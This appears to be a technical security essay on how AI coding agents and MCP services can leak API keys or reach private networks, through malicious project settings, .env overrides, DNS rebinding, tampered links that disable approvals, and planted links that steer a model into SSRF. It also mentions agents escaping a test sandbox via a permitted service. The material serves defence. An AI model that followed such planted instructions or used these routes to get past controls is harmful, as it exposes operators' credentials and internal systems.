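Human approval is therefore a reasonable safeguard for settings whose effects are clear from the request, but a weak one for endpoints and credentials. The owner should supply those values as well as approve them. For example, OpenClaw's guided set-up for web search collects the answers from the operator, and an agent can't start it from a delegated chat. When an operator enters an exact command in the setup chat to set a password or key, OpenClaw handles the command without sending it to a model. An agent can still request changes to individual settings, so an operator who wants to enter every endpoint personally has to refuse any request that would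 set one.

Operators also need a way to find bad changes that get through. OpenClaw keeps a history of configuration changes, including manual edits to the file. The history lists which settings changed but not their values, so the operator needs a backup to find an old address. If the search server's address changed on a day when the operator didn't touch it, they should restore the old address and revoke any key the agent may have sent to the new one. OpenClaw also has an `openclaw security audit` command, which warns about dangerous switches that are on.

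## When project files, links or other outsiders can set the endpoint

Agents read settings from the projects they open, and anyone may have written a project's files. If the program treats those files as part of its configuration, a stranger's address can reach the exempt path along with the operator's own. Assumption 1 then fails, even if the model behaves correctly and the operator refuses every configuration change it requests.

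### Configuration layers

Agent programs usually combine configuration from several layers. The developers supply built-in defaults, and the organisation, the user and the project can each add a file. When two layers set the same option, the program chooses between them using a fixed order of precedence.

Anthropic's *Settings files and precedence* describes the order of precedence for settings in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The table lists the layers from strongest to weakest, with example values for `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL`, the address where Claude Code sends its requests to the model.

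| Layer | Who can write it | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| Managed settings | The organisation's administrator | Not set |
| Command line | The user, for one session | Not set |
| Project local file | The user, for one project | Not set |
| Shared project file | Anyone whose changes enter the project | `https://example.net` |
| User file | The user, for every project | `https://gateway.example.com` |
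| Built-in default | Anthropic | `https://api.anthropic.com` |

Claude Code uses the value from the highest-priority layer that sets one. In this example, once the user has trusted the project's folder, requests go to `example.net`, even though the user's own file has a different address.

This order makes sense for most settings. A team may want everyone on a project to run the same checks after each edit, whatever they prefer elsewhere, so the more specific file overrides the more general one. But the person who wrote a project's settings may have no authority over the machine that uses them. Developers usually get a project by cloning its repository, which copies the folder and its history from a site such as GitHub. The copy includes the shared settings file, `.claude/settings.json`. Files like this, which belong to the project but configure the agent, are called workspace files.

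Environment variables, the named values a program inherits from whatever started it, can rank above or below settings files. According to Anthropic, `ANTHROPIC_MODEL` in the user's shell overrides the model named in any settings file, but `ANTHROPIC_DEFAULT_MODEL` applies only if no settings file names one. Someone other than the user may set a variable. Backslash Security's *Your Claude Code Token Might End Somewhere You Don’t Expect* (2026) lists possible sources, including a shell profile, a container definition and the settings of an automated job. Projects often supply the last two.

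### CVE-2026-21852: an API key sent before the trust prompt

`ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` has legitimate uses, such as sending Claude Code's traffic through a company gateway that records employees' model requests or controls spending.

Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026), researchers at the security company Check Point, describe in *Caught in the Hook* how the setting could expose a developer's API key. While investigating what a project's settings file could control, they used the file to send Claude Code's traffic through a proxy on their own machine so they could watch it. When they started Claude Code, several requests arrived before they could answer the trust prompt, which asks whether the user trusts the folder. Every request included the full API key, and some also appeared to contain the project's file names and recent commit messages.

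In an attack, events would happen in this order:

1. A stranger publishes a repository whose settings file gives their own server as `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL`.
2. A developer clones the repository and starts Claude Code in its folder.
3. Claude Code reads the file and adopts the address.
4. Claude Code sends its first requests, with the developer's key, to the stranger's server.
5. The trust prompt appears. The developer can refuse, but the stranger already has the key.

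The request violated the condition on credentials, because the developer had never supplied the key for use with that server. As in the LiteLLM flaw, a check for private addresses would not have helped.

Donenfeld and Vanunu reported the flaw on 28 October 2025, and Anthropic fixed it on 28 December. MITRE's *Claude Code Leaks Data via Malicious Environment Configuration Before Trust Confirmation* (2026), published on 21 January, gives Claude Code 2.0.65 as the first safe version. Claude Code now sends no API requests until the user accepts the trust prompt.

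The flaw scores 5.3 out of 10 (medium) in MITRE's record, based on a low loss of confidential information and no harm to other systems. That seems too low for a stolen key. Anthropic's customers can group several keys into a workspace with shared file storage, and Donenfeld and Vanunu found that one key was enough to read or delete files that colleagues had uploaded. Anyone holding the key could also run up charges on the account. On the day of publication, CISA listed no known exploitation.

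### When consent has to come

The fix for CVE-2026-21852 still lets a project set the address, but makes Claude Code wait for the user's answer before using it. Waiting matters because a refusal can't bring back a key that has already left the machine. The developer would have to realise that someone had taken the key, then revoke it.

An agent may need to read a project's settings before it asks, so that it can describe them. It just can't act on them yet:

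```
open_project(folder):
    project = read_settings(folder)      # read, but don't apply
    config = combine(defaults, user, organisation)
    if user_accepts(folder, project):
        config = combine(defaults, user, project, organisation)
    connect(config)                      # first network request
```

Here each layer overrides the ones before it. If the user refuses, the project's values never enter the configuration.

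The same researchers had already found another way around the prompt. A project can list MCP servers and the commands that start them. Claude Code was supposed to ask the user before running those commands. But a stranger who wrote the list could also approve the servers in advance in the project's settings file, so the commands ran before the user could read the dialog. Anthropic fixed this in September 2025, five weeks before the researchers reported that the API key could leak too.

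The news site Forkast describes a similar flaw in Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant. The flaw let the assistant load a project's MCP settings and run the commands in them without first asking for consent.

Consent can also last too long. Backslash Security tested Claude Code in July 2026 and found that it stores trust for a folder's path without recording what the settings contained. If a developer trusts a project and later downloads an update, a new `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` in that update takes effect without another prompt. Trust also extends to every folder inside a trusted one. On the researchers' machine, the home directory was already trusted, so any repository cloned into it opened without a prompt.

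In Claude Code version 2.1.220, with the folder trusted and the address set only in the project's file, three requests reached the researchers' server. They carried the token that the tool receives when a user signs in. Anyone with this token can use the model as that user, read their profile and upload files, but can't create API keys or take over the account.

### OpenClaw's workspace `.env` files

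OpenClaw had a longer series of problems with a different kind of workspace file. Many projects keep environment variables for their own programs, such as the address of a test database, in a file named `.env` in their main folder. OpenClaw loaded the `.env` file from the folder where it started, and some of the variables changed OpenClaw's own behaviour.

GCVE's *GHSA-8RH7-6779-CJQQ* (2026), published on 1 April, was the first advisory in the series. OpenClaw read the project's `.env` before its own trusted configuration, and the project's values could override the operator's. Presumably OpenClaw didn't overwrite variables that were already set when it loaded the trusted configuration, so the values it read first took effect. OSV's *GHSA-8rh7-6779-cjqq* (2026) rates the flaw critical, at 9.6 out of 10. The fix, whose title appears in Averlon's *GHSA-8rh7-6779-cjqq*, filtered untrusted entries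 from the file.

Six more advisories followed for variables that the filter missed. OpenClaw's version numbers are based on dates, so the table also shows roughly when each fix came out.

| Fixed in | What a project's `.env` could set | What could happen |
|---|---|---|
| 2026.3.28 | Security-sensitive settings in general | A stranger takes over the configuration |
| 2026.3.31 | The trusted location of OpenClaw's bundled plugins | OpenClaw trusts a stranger's plugins as its own |
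| 2026.4.9 | Update sources, gateway URLs, the path of the browser program | Updates or gateway traffic go through a stranger's server |
| 2026.4.20 | More variables whose names begin with `OPENCLAW_` | A stranger interferes with updates and installation |
| 2026.4.20 | `MINIMAX_API_HOST` | A stranger receives the operator's MiniMax key |
| 2026.4.22 | Server addresses for Matrix, Mattermost and other chat services | Chat traffic goes to a stranger's server |
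| 2026.5.28 | Credentials for model providers | Confidential data or credentials leak |

The second flaw became public two days after the first. GitLab's *GHSA-qcj9-wwgw-6gm8* (2026) rates it 7.8 (high). In an assessment reproduced in Vulners' *GHSA-QCJ9-WWGW-6GM8*, the maintainers confirmed that version 2026.3.28, which contained the first fix, still let a project change the plugin folder.

OpenClaw then began blocking groups of variables. The fix in OSV's *GHSA-7wv4-cc7p-jhxc* (2026), published on 17 April, covered individual names and what the advisory calls "key families". Eight days later, GitLab's *GHSA-hxvm-xjvf-93f3* (2026) reported that these groups were still too narrow. One variable that got through was `OPENCLAW_GIT_DIR`, which could affect how OpenClaw updated itself. According to Corgea, a security company, the next fix stopped projects from setting any variable that starts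 with `OPENCLAW_`.

That rule didn't cover variables named after other companies. MiniMax provides language models, and OpenClaw used `MINIMAX_API_HOST` to set where it sent MiniMax requests. An attacker could change this variable through a project and receive the operator's API key with the next request, according to the GitHub Advisory Database's entry for CVE-2026-44992. The fix blocked the variable and removed the code that used it to set the destination. The second change is stronger because it works even if the block fails.

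In a release with a version number dated two days later, OpenClaw fixed CVE-2026-45003, which affected connections to chat services. This time the maintainers blocked both the specific variables and general patterns for base URLs and API hosts, according to the GitHub Advisory Database. The variable for a Matrix chat server needed its own rule because Matrix calls its servers "homeservers".

These patterns probably also protect the search server on the example host, because the ending of `SEARXNG_BASE_URL` fits the general rule for base URLs. The variable doesn't appear in any of the advisories, so it isn't clear whether a project could have changed it before version 2026.4.22. An operator who set the address in OpenClaw's configuration file would have been safe from such a change, because that file takes precedence over the variable.

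The last flaw in the table, CVE-2026-59261, let a project override the operator's provider credentials rather than an address, according to the security company Mondoo, which scores it at 8.4. A stranger might, for example, replace the operator's API key with their own. The requests would still go to the real provider, but through an account the stranger controls, so a check on the destination wouldn't catch the change.

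### Blocking variables by name

The maintainers spent two months adding to this filter, and each addition was reasonable on its own. But a forbidden list goes out of date here, as it did for configuration changes written by the model, because each new service may bring its own variables for an address and a key. The MiniMax flaw first appeared in version 2026.4.5, a week after the original filter, so the filter would have been out of date by then even if it had been complete when released.

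You also can't always tell what a variable does from its name. A separate advisory in the GitHub Advisory Database describes one that selected the executable for Homebrew, a program that installs other software. The variable looks nothing like a web address, but it could determine which program ran on the operator's machine. The flaw has a severity score of 8.8 (high).

A permitted list would be better, but OpenClaw could also stop taking any of its own settings from the project's `.env`. It already has a separate, trusted `.env` for the operator, which the fix for the chat services left in place. Operators who prefer environment variables can set them there. When the agent runs one of the project's programs, it can pass the project's variables to that program without using them itself.

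This would inconvenience some people. A freelancer who keeps a different model provider's key in each client's project, so that each client pays for their own project, would have to move those keys to separate profiles outside the projects. The inconvenience seems justified, given how many fixes the present arrangement has needed.

The maintainers rated several of these flaws as medium because the operator has to run OpenClaw from a folder that an attacker controls. That rating is reasonable for someone who uses OpenClaw as a personal assistant and always starts it from the same folder, but it is less reassuring for programmers, who routinely open other people's projects.

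### Local requests and links

Some programs treat an outsider as the operator even though they don't read outside settings from a file. In its default local mode, Paperclip, a platform for managing groups of AI agents, accepted connections only through loopback and treated every request as coming from an administrator. Oasis Security's *Breaking the Paperclip* explains that this assumption fails because a web browser on the developer's machine also runs code from strangers' websites.

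Browsers normally stop a page on one site from controlling a service on another. DNS rebinding gets around this by repointing the page's hostname to 127.0.0.1, which the browser still treats as the same site.

In Paperclip, a web page could import an agent and run commands on the developer's machine. Infosecurity Magazine's *Paperclip AI Flaws Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Commands* reports a severity of 9.6 and a fix in version 0.3.1, which checks the hostname in each request. The check works because the browser still sends the attacker's hostname after that name starts resolving to loopback. NVD's *CVE-2026-77087 Detail* attributes the flaw to the lack of that check.

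Companies can use ChatGPT's agent builder to create agents that read email, search shared files and send messages. It had a similar flaw that affected signed-in users. According to Zenity Labs, the security company that found it, the user was supposed to keep control by writing the instructions, approving the tools and deciding whether to publish the agent. But the builder also accepted instructions from a link and carried them out automatically.

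The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent* describes how one click on a link could make the builder create and publish an agent that took orders from a stranger's emails and sent back the results. The instructions in the link also turned off the approvals that would have interrupted it. Zenity Labs reported the flaw on 4 June 2026, and OpenAI fixed it on 8 June by removing the link parameter.

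OpenAI had dealt with a related problem a year earlier. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* describes a link that could submit a prompt to ChatGPT. OpenAI addressed this in April 2025 by limiting automatic submission. In both cases, the login identified the account but not who had written the instructions. The builder could have put the link's text into an empty form and waited for the user to submit it. Even then, the user would have needed to see what the text asked for, particularly the changes to approvals.

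### Whether opening a project means accepting its settings

In *The Repository That Steals Your API Key*, the programmer Santilli reports that Claude Code 2.1.7 sent a key to an address from a project's settings file without asking anyone. He was testing the tool's non-interactive mode, which people use in scripts and which has no trust prompt. Anthropic replied that the behaviour was "documented and purposeful" and that users are responsible for choosing trusted repositories.

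A good argument for this position is that a developer who opens a project often goes on to run its code, which can usually read any key stored in their account. A stranger who wants the key therefore doesn't need a settings file to get it. On this view, the important decision is whether to trust the project at all, and a separate warning about one setting would add little.

But people also open projects they don't intend to run, perhaps to have the agent explain the code or check whether it is safe. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) gives the example of a job applicant who receives a project as a take-home test. The applicant might sensibly ask an agent to inspect it first. If the agent applies the project's settings to read it, the inspection puts the key at risk.

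Automated jobs are a harder case. Many software teams run one whenever someone proposes a code change, and an agent in the job might summarise the change. The proposal can come from a stranger, and nobody is there to answer a prompt. A team that follows Anthropic's advice can't safely use non-interactive mode for this unless it keeps the stranger's settings away from the agent or the key away from the job.

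#### What the prompt tells the user

Even when a prompt appears, it may not give the user enough information. Adversa AI's *TrustFall* (2026) reports that Claude Code's dialog once warned about a project's MCP servers and let the user leave them off. From version 2.1, Anthropic replaced that warning with a more general question about whether the user created or trusts the project. The earlier warning was among the improvements that Donenfeld and Vanunu had noted after reporting their first flaw.

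Claude Code isn't unusual in this respect. Adversa AI tested four coding agents, and Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* notes that each asks for permission in a single dialog, which in most cases defaults to "yes".

A developer can often decide whether to trust a project because they know whether it came from a colleague, a well-known organisation or a stranger. They are much less likely to know that its settings file would send their API key to a new server. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* describes several other kinds of file that can affect an agent, including lists of MCP servers, commands that run at set moments, and instructions for the model. A user would have to find and understand all of these before answering "yes" could reasonably count as accepting each one.

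According to Backslash Security, declining the prompt closes Claude Code, so a cautious user can't continue in the project with its settings turned off. Someone who needs to finish a task will probably accept the prompt.

Backslash Security suggests showing a prompt that names the destination before a credential is sent anywhere unusual. This would be a clear improvement, since a developer working on a hobby project would have good reason to suspect an unfamiliar server. It would help less in a company, where an employee who sees `https://llm-gateway.example.net` may not know whether it belongs to their employer.

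Santilli proposed several remedies to Anthropic. One was to block four named variables in project files, which would stop the attack he found but would have the same weakness as OpenClaw's filter. Another was to ignore a project's environment variables in non-interactive mode unless the user adds an option to the command. This is better for automated jobs, because a job run without that option would keep using the normal address.

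Anthropic rated Backslash Security's report "Informative", its category for a finding that doesn't require a fix as a vulnerability.

### Settings that a project should not control

Agents would be less useful to teams if they ignored every project setting. A reasonable policy would decide which settings a project can control based on what a stranger could do with each one.

| Setting | Accept it from a project? | Reason |
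|---|---|---|
| Addresses that receive the operator's keys or conversations | No | The operator chose a different recipient |
| The agent's own API keys | No | Requests could run under a stranger's account |
| Proxies and private-network switches | No | They affect every address the tools can reach |
| Plugin folders, update sources and program paths | No | They determine which code runs |
| Rules that let a tool act without asking | Only after the user approves each rule | They reduce the user's control |
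| Rules that block a tool or make it ask | Yes | They can only make the agent more careful |
| Code style and similar preferences | Yes | They affect only the work on that project |

Anthropic already follows parts of this division. According to Anthropic, Claude Code applies a project's rules for blocking tools immediately, but applies the project's rules for allowing tools only after the user trusts the folder. Since version 2.1.257, a project can't turn off permission checks entirely. It also can't choose where Claude Code sends telemetry. Claude Code also ignores a project's labels for the model menu. Anthropic says this prevents a cloned repository from relabeling the menu.

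By comparison, the protection for the model provider's address looks weak. Most environment variables set by a project take effect only after the user trusts the project, and in Backslash Security's tests `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` was one of them. The variable that adds headers to Claude Code's requests has a similar gap. Anthropic requires approval if an organisation delivers a value for it from Anthropic's server and that value sets a credential or changes the routing. A value from a project follows the ordinary timing rules, so a stranger's value faces a weaker check than an employer's.

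The program has to decide whether to accept an address based on who supplied it. Distinguishing stricter rules from looser ones works well for permissions, but a program can't measure whether replacing one server with another makes the agent more or less careful.

Teams that need a gateway have other ways to set one. An administrator can put the address in managed settings, which no project can override. A small team without an administrator can ask each member to enter the address once in a layer that overrides the project's settings, such as the project local file. An open-source project rarely has a good reason to handle its contributors' model requests.

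In Anthropic's cloud service, the agent's threads in a project shared by several people already ignore all of the repository's environment variables. Local sessions could do the same for endpoints and credentials while still accepting the project's other preferences.

Until agents do this, operators can reduce the risk. Reviewers should read changes to `.claude/settings.json` or `.env` as carefully as changes to the code, including in projects they have trusted for years. Automated jobs should use a credential with few permissions. Backslash Security found that Anthropic's servers blocked its automation token from accessing the account's API keys. No project file could change that limit, because the servers enforced it.

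## When a configured service fetches addresses for the model

Some configured services connect to addresses that the model sends them, which can leave a way into the private network even when the operator has protected every setting. A page reader, for example, opens a web page in a browser and returns the text. The agent connects to the page reader at the address the operator configured and passes it a URL that the model chose. The agent's policy covers the page reader's address (the outer address) but may not check the URL inside the request (the inner address).

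### One request with two addresses

Suppose the operator installs a page reader on the example host and configures the reader's address as `http://localhost:3000`. The model then reads a stranger's web page, which contains a planted link to the office wiki, and asks the page reader to open that link.

| Component | Address | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | `http://localhost:3000` | Approves the page reader in the configuration |
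| Model | `http://192.168.1.20/wiki` | Picks the link after reading the stranger's page |
| Agent program | `http://localhost:3000` | Allows the connection on the exempt path and forwards the link as text |
| Page reader | `http://192.168.1.20/wiki` | Connects, unless it has rules of its own |
| Wiki | None | Answers, because the request comes from inside the office |

The agent evaluates the policy function for allow(operator, `localhost:3000`) and gets yes. The function would return no for allow(model, `192.168.1.20`), but no component evaluates it unless the page reader's programmers added a check. The agent's log may show only a routine connection to the page reader.

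The inner address can also point somewhere different for the service than for the agent. If the page reader runs on another machine, `localhost` in the model's URL refers to that machine, and a hostname may resolve to a different address there.

An agent can fall back on a self-hosted scraper when a fetch fails, as OpenClaw can with Firecrawl. This is reasonable if the URL passed the agent's checks and the page itself caused the failure. But a program that treated a refused URL as a failed page would send the scraper the addresses that the strict path had blocked.

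### The Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the common standard for connecting agents to services like this page reader. An MCP server is a program that offers tools in a standard format. The agent requests a list of the server's tools and their arguments, then passes the list to the model. This lets an operator add a service without changing the agent's code.

The drawback is that the agent program has little information about what a tool does. An argument called `page` might be a number, a title or a URL, and the server may build an address out of several harmless-looking pieces.

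The security researcher Syed (2026), in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*, describes two assumptions that often fail. The application that runs the model relies on the server to limit what its tools can do, and the server relies on the application to send vetted arguments. Syed wants servers to treat every argument as untrusted. His document is a working draft with no official standing, submitted to the IETF, which publishes internet standards.

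According to Syed, the MCP specification contains no binding security requirements. Meiri, who manages AI security research at the internet company Akamai, expected the version due on 28 July 2026 to leave developers responsible for building critical security boundaries.

Agent programs restrict the tool server's address. *MCP 设置对象结构*, part of the documentation for the open-source chat program LibreChat, shows a setting that permits one private host on one port, such as `host.docker.internal:8080`. This is the narrow kind of exemption that assumption 3 requires. But a URL in a tool's arguments travels inside the permitted connection, so a rule about the server's address can't block it.

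A server can also send addresses to the agent's side. In *MCP Security Research*, the researcher felixbillieres reports that a hostile MCP server could include an address in its reply to a login attempt, and the agent's side would fetch it without checking where it led. He lists Claude Desktop and Claude Code among the affected programs. The server's owner wouldn't see the response, which limits the harm, but the request would still come from inside the operator's network. Anthropic closed his report as a duplicate.

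### The fixes disclosed in October 2026

Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, reported on 6 October that five organisations had fixed SSRF flaws in their MCP servers after hearing from Syed. They were Google, JPMorgan, Weaviate (which makes a database for AI applications), France's interministerial digital directorate (DINUM) and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. Each server built a request from a URL, path or endpoint it received, without checking where the address led. Whoever steered the agent could therefore choose what the server contacted, including internal systems.

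JPMorgan's documentation search server has two tools that fetch content. One checked the URL's domain against a list of permitted sites, but the other fetched any URL it received. The Amazon project from which the bank adapted the server didn't have this flaw, because it never fetched the caller's URL. Syed rates the flaw as medium severity and says JPMorgan confirmed it and deployed a fix.

Weaviate's fix limits the endpoint settings in its Google module to Google's API hosts. This is about as strong as a fix can be, because the module has no reason to contact any other host. DINUM's server, which gives agents access to France's open-data platform, fetched URLs supplied by data providers, so people who might never have used the agent could choose which addresses the server contacted.

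Syed had argued in May that the problem was structural, and predicted that teams with no shared code or owner would all produce it. The five fixes support him, but they don't show how common the flaw is, because he was looking for it. Apart from Google's flaw, most of the details come from his own account. He also says five US federal MCP servers, including one for veterans' benefit claims, still have open findings.

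CloudSEK, a security company, cites a BlueRock Security analysis that found 36.7% of more than 7,000 MCP servers vulnerable to SSRF. This figure needs careful interpretation because a server that fetches any URL is dangerous on a machine inside a hospital network, but much less so in a container that can reach only the public internet.

### Three flaws in Google's Toolbox

Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases connects agents to databases and other data sources. For a source reached over the web, the operator sets a base address and any credentials in the configuration, according to Google's *HTTP* documentation. The model may then fill in part of the path. Three flaws published in 2026 let a caller bypass the operator's configuration.

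According to OSV's *CVE-2026-11720*, the Toolbox checked that the caller's text didn't change the host, but the finished URL could still point outside the configured path. An operator who meant to allow access to only one folder of an internal service might therefore have exposed the rest of it. The 21 May release notes in *github googleapis/mcp-toolbox v1.3.0* (2026) list a fix for this kind of flaw.

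The flaw Syed reported involved redirects. According to NIST's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail* (2026), the Toolbox cleaned the caller's parameters, but its web client had no policy for redirects and didn't check the addresses they led to. A caller could supply a path that made the configured server redirect the client elsewhere, and the client would follow. The flaw affected versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0, and Google scores it 8.0 out of 10 (high).

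The security company IONIX's summary, *CVE-2026-14540*, says the fix was released in version 1.5.0 on 18 June. The new guard checks addresses when the Toolbox starts and protects against DNS rebinding. Operators can permit private networks in general with `allowPrivateNetworks` or list particular ranges in `allowedIpRanges`. An operator whose data source is on an office network should use `allowedIpRanges`, because `allowPrivateNetworks` would presumably also let a redirect reach the office's other machines.

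The Toolbox's health-records tool exposed a credential as well. The tool downloads long results page by page, and OSV's *CVE-2026-16481* (2026) reports that it accepted any address for the next page. The client attached its access token to every request, regardless of the host. A link planted in the returned data could have sent the token to an attacker's server, which would breach the condition on credentials. The severity score of 8.4 seems fair, since the token could presumably have given access to more of the records.

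All three flaws were in code that already had a configured destination. Even when a tool has a fixed base address, a path, a redirect or a next-page link can become an inner address that needs checking.

### Checks that needed another fix

Other MCP servers had checks that failed. The package mcp-fetch-server, which downloads pages for agents, had a function to recognise private addresses, but Snyk's *Server-side Request Forgery (SSRF) Affecting mcp-fetch-server package, versions &lt;1.1.0* (2025) reports that callers could bypass it. Version 1.1.0 fixed the problem but had another flaw in the functions that validate URLs and resolved addresses. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-141591* (2026) scores that flaw at 9.2 (critical), and version 1.2.0 fixed it.

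A server for CKAN, the software behind many open-data portals, had similar problems. Its tools let the caller name the portal to query and, before version 0.4.85, accepted any address. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-33060* (2026) points out that a program for reading open data has no legitimate reason to contact a metadata service or an internal network. The developers added a hostname check, but according to OSV's *CVE-2026-53509*, it missed alternative names for the local machine, such as `ip6-localhost`. Version 0.4.106 added those names to its blocklist.

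Judging from that description, the new check still examines the hostname instead of the address it resolves to. If so, a stranger's hostname that resolves to a private address could pass. A list of permitted portals would be safer, and most operators could write one because they know which portals they use.

Browsers are harder to restrict. CraftedSignal's *Server-Side Request Forgery in mcp-webresearch (CVE-2026-65056)* (2026) reports that version 0.1.7 of mcp-webresearch, a server that opens pages in a real browser, checked a URL's protocol but accepted private addresses. Internal pages, including any credentials on them, could then enter the model's context. Checking the first URL properly would fix only part of this, because a web page can make the browser load images, frames and data from other addresses. Syed adds that such a server may use a person's own browser profile, which could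 let it open internal sites where that person is already signed in.

### Where to check the inner address

An operator or programmer can put the inner check in the agent, the service or the network around the service, and the check can use different information in each place.

| Place | What it can see | What it can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, before forwarding | That the model supplied the value, and in which conversation | The service's DNS answers, its redirects, and whether an argument becomes an address |
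| Service, before fetching | The address it is about to use, and each redirect | Who chose the URL, unless the agent passes that on |
| Network around the service | Every connection that leaves, whichever code opened it | Who chose the destination, and why |

Of the three, only the agent has direct evidence of who supplied the URL. If it can identify a tool as a page reader, it can block `http://192.168.1.20/wiki` before the tool receives it. This check takes little effort and stops the simplest cases, but it misses hostnames that resolve to a private address only inside the service's network.

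That limit matters more when the agent runs somewhere else. OpenAI offers a tunnel that lets its products use an MCP server inside a company's private network. A small program inside the network collects the requests and returns the answers, so the company doesn't have to accept incoming connections. The model's arguments still arrive inside the firewall, but the agent runs outside it and may be unable to look up the company's internal hostnames.

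The service is best placed to check the address, because it makes the final lookup and can apply the strict path's checks in order. Syed would require it to check the resolved address at connection time, and advises against following redirects by default. But the service can't apply different rules depending on who supplied the address unless it is given that information. For example, a page reader that also archives the office wiki every night needs access to the wiki, and a request from the model may look identical to one from the archiving job.

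A network-level check works even if the service's programmers made a mistake. Stacklok's *Who are your MCP servers talking to?* describes ToolHive, which runs each MCP server in a container and routes its outgoing traffic through a proxy. The operator lists the hosts and ports that the server may contact. For a server that only works with GitHub, this list is short and effective. A page reader needs most of the public web, so its rule has to permit everything except private address ranges.

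These controls have gaps. Stacklok's *Network isolation* warns that the proxy can't intercept traffic from a container that shares the host's network. ToolHive also has an option that lets a container contact the host machine, and Stacklok notes that this option opens every port, regardless of which ports the operator has listed.

If an operator can add only one check, the network is usually the best place for it, because operators can't rewrite every service they install. Programmers who publish a page reader should still build the check into it, because many operators will run the reader without network rules.

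If a service has a legitimate need to reach internal addresses, the operator can run two copies of it. One accepts requests only from the nightly archive job. The agent uses the other, which runs on a network segment that can't reach private addresses. The operator then has two programs to maintain, but neither needs code to infer who chose a URL.

### The reach of an approved service

GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) argues that permitting a destination also permits that destination's own connections. Operators tend to consider what data could leave through a service but overlook what the service could contact on the agent's behalf.

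The policy function can express this. Let F(*v*) be the set of destinations that a service *v* will contact when a caller asks it to. The policy is supposed to limit the model to R(model), the public internet. If the model can use services *v*₁ to *v*ₙ, its actual reach is:

R(model) ∪ F(*v*₁) ∪ F(*v*₂) ∪ … ∪ F(*v*ₙ)

The limit holds only if every F(*v*) is inside R(model). This restates assumption 4 so that an operator can check it one service at a time. A search server that accepts only words adds nothing private, but a page reader without checks adds every machine it can connect to. One such service is enough to bypass the strict path's restrictions.

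Operators sometimes deliberately give a tool access to private data, such as an internal database it needs to answer questions. They can limit that access by giving the tool an account that reads only the necessary tables. A page reader that doesn't check the addresses it fetches also gives access to the database's network, but without anyone having decided to allow it.

Flaws in the service can also make F(*v*) larger than the service's designers intended. During an OpenAI evaluation in July 2026, agents reached the internet through a service that the test environment permitted. An operator should therefore consider everything the service's machine can reach, including destinations the service doesn't need.

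GitLab recommends limiting a service's outgoing connections to the destinations it needs and blocking any functions the agent never uses. It also suggests treating an internal service as internet-facing if an untrusted workload can contact it. For the example host, this would mean updating the page reader as promptly as a public web server and giving it the same login requirements, even though it only listens on `localhost`.

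Many MCP servers currently fall short of that. TROOPERS's conference talk summary *Breaking the Control Plane* notes that they hold access tokens, read and write local files, and often accept connections from any machine by default. On an office network, a colleague's infected laptop could then use the page reader directly, bypassing any check in the agent.

The service may also be another agent. Syed describes a chain in which an agent passes a task to a second agent, which inherits the trust given to the first and may have tools that the first lacks. The preprint *Protocol Pivoting* (2026) describes three such scenarios, which are analyses of how these systems could fail, not reports of real attacks. For the operator, F(*v*) for the second agent still includes everything its own tools will fetch.

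## How to carry and enforce the source of each value

When an agent program first reads an address, its code can identify the source, such as the operator's configuration file, a project's `.env` or a tool call from the model. By the time another part of the program opens the connection, the address is usually a plain string with no record of its source, as the wiki's address was when the page reader in the last example received it. Many of the flaws described so far happened because a program used the exempt path or attached a key when it no longer had a record of who supplied the address.

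A program can avoid this by recording each address's provenance (who supplied it) and keeping that record with the address until the connection opens.

### Attaching and keeping a label

The code that reads the operator's configuration labels each address `operator`, and the code that reads project files uses the label `project`. The code that receives a tool call labels every argument `model`, whatever the argument contains. Redirects and links in tool results get the label `remote`.

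The program has to assign the label itself, because if a tool had an argument called `source`, a model under prompt injection could write `operator` in it. Millstone and colleagues apply the same principle to an agent's identity, which their system attaches outside the arguments the agent controls.

A string has no room for a label, so the program needs a small record that contains both:

```
{ url: "http://localhost:8888", source: "operator" }
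```

A program can easily lose labels when it merges configuration layers. Suppose the operator has set the search server to `http://localhost:8888`, but a project's file sets it to `http://10.0.0.5` and takes precedence. A program that labels the merged result "configuration" will connect to 10.0.0.5 on the exempt path. If the project's value keeps its own label, `project`, the strict path blocks the address, so search stops working and the operator can find out why.

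Saving a value to disk can also erase its label. If the model changes a setting and the program writes the change to the operator's file, the program will read it back as `operator` after a restart. The program should either refuse such changes or store the original label beside the value. If the owner approved a change, the program should record both who proposed the value and who approved it. That way, if a server the model suggested turns out to be hostile, the operator can list every other endpoint that came from the model.

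The easiest choice is to label everything in a tool result `remote`. Finer labels require the program to know which fields contain addresses, and many tools don't declare this. Millstone and colleagues cite a 2026 measurement of 100 popular open-source MCP servers, in which only 234 of 1,856 tools described the format of their output.

### The combining rule

When several parties contribute to one address, the endpoint is only as trusted as the least trusted party that can determine its host. "Host" here includes the port, because different ports on one machine lead to different programs.

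Let P(*e*) be the set of parties able to determine the host of endpoint *e*, and let R(*p*) again be the set of destinations that party *p* could reach without the agent's help. The program may connect *e* to a destination *d* only if:

*d* is in R(*p*) for every *p* in P(*e*).

With one party, this is the same as the earlier policy function. Each additional party can only reduce the set of permitted destinations.

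The rule gives different results for three values on the example host:

- The search tool builds `http://localhost:8888/search?q=weather`. The operator supplied the host and port, and the model supplied only the word "weather". P contains the operator alone, so the program allows the connection. If the program used an unsafe joining function that let the model's text replace the host, P would also contain the model, and the program would have to refuse.
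- A project's settings file gives `http://10.0.0.5` as the search server. P contains the project's author, who can't reach that address, so the program refuses.
- The search server returns a page with a link to `http://192.168.1.20/wiki`, and the model asks to open it. The operator chose the search server, but a stranger wrote the link and the model picked it. P contains the stranger and the model, so the program refuses.

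If the project's file had named a public server instead, the rule would have allowed the connection, because anyone can reach a public server. The condition on credentials would keep the operator's key from being sent there, but whoever runs the server would still receive the searches. The program therefore also has to reject project settings for endpoints that receive private data.

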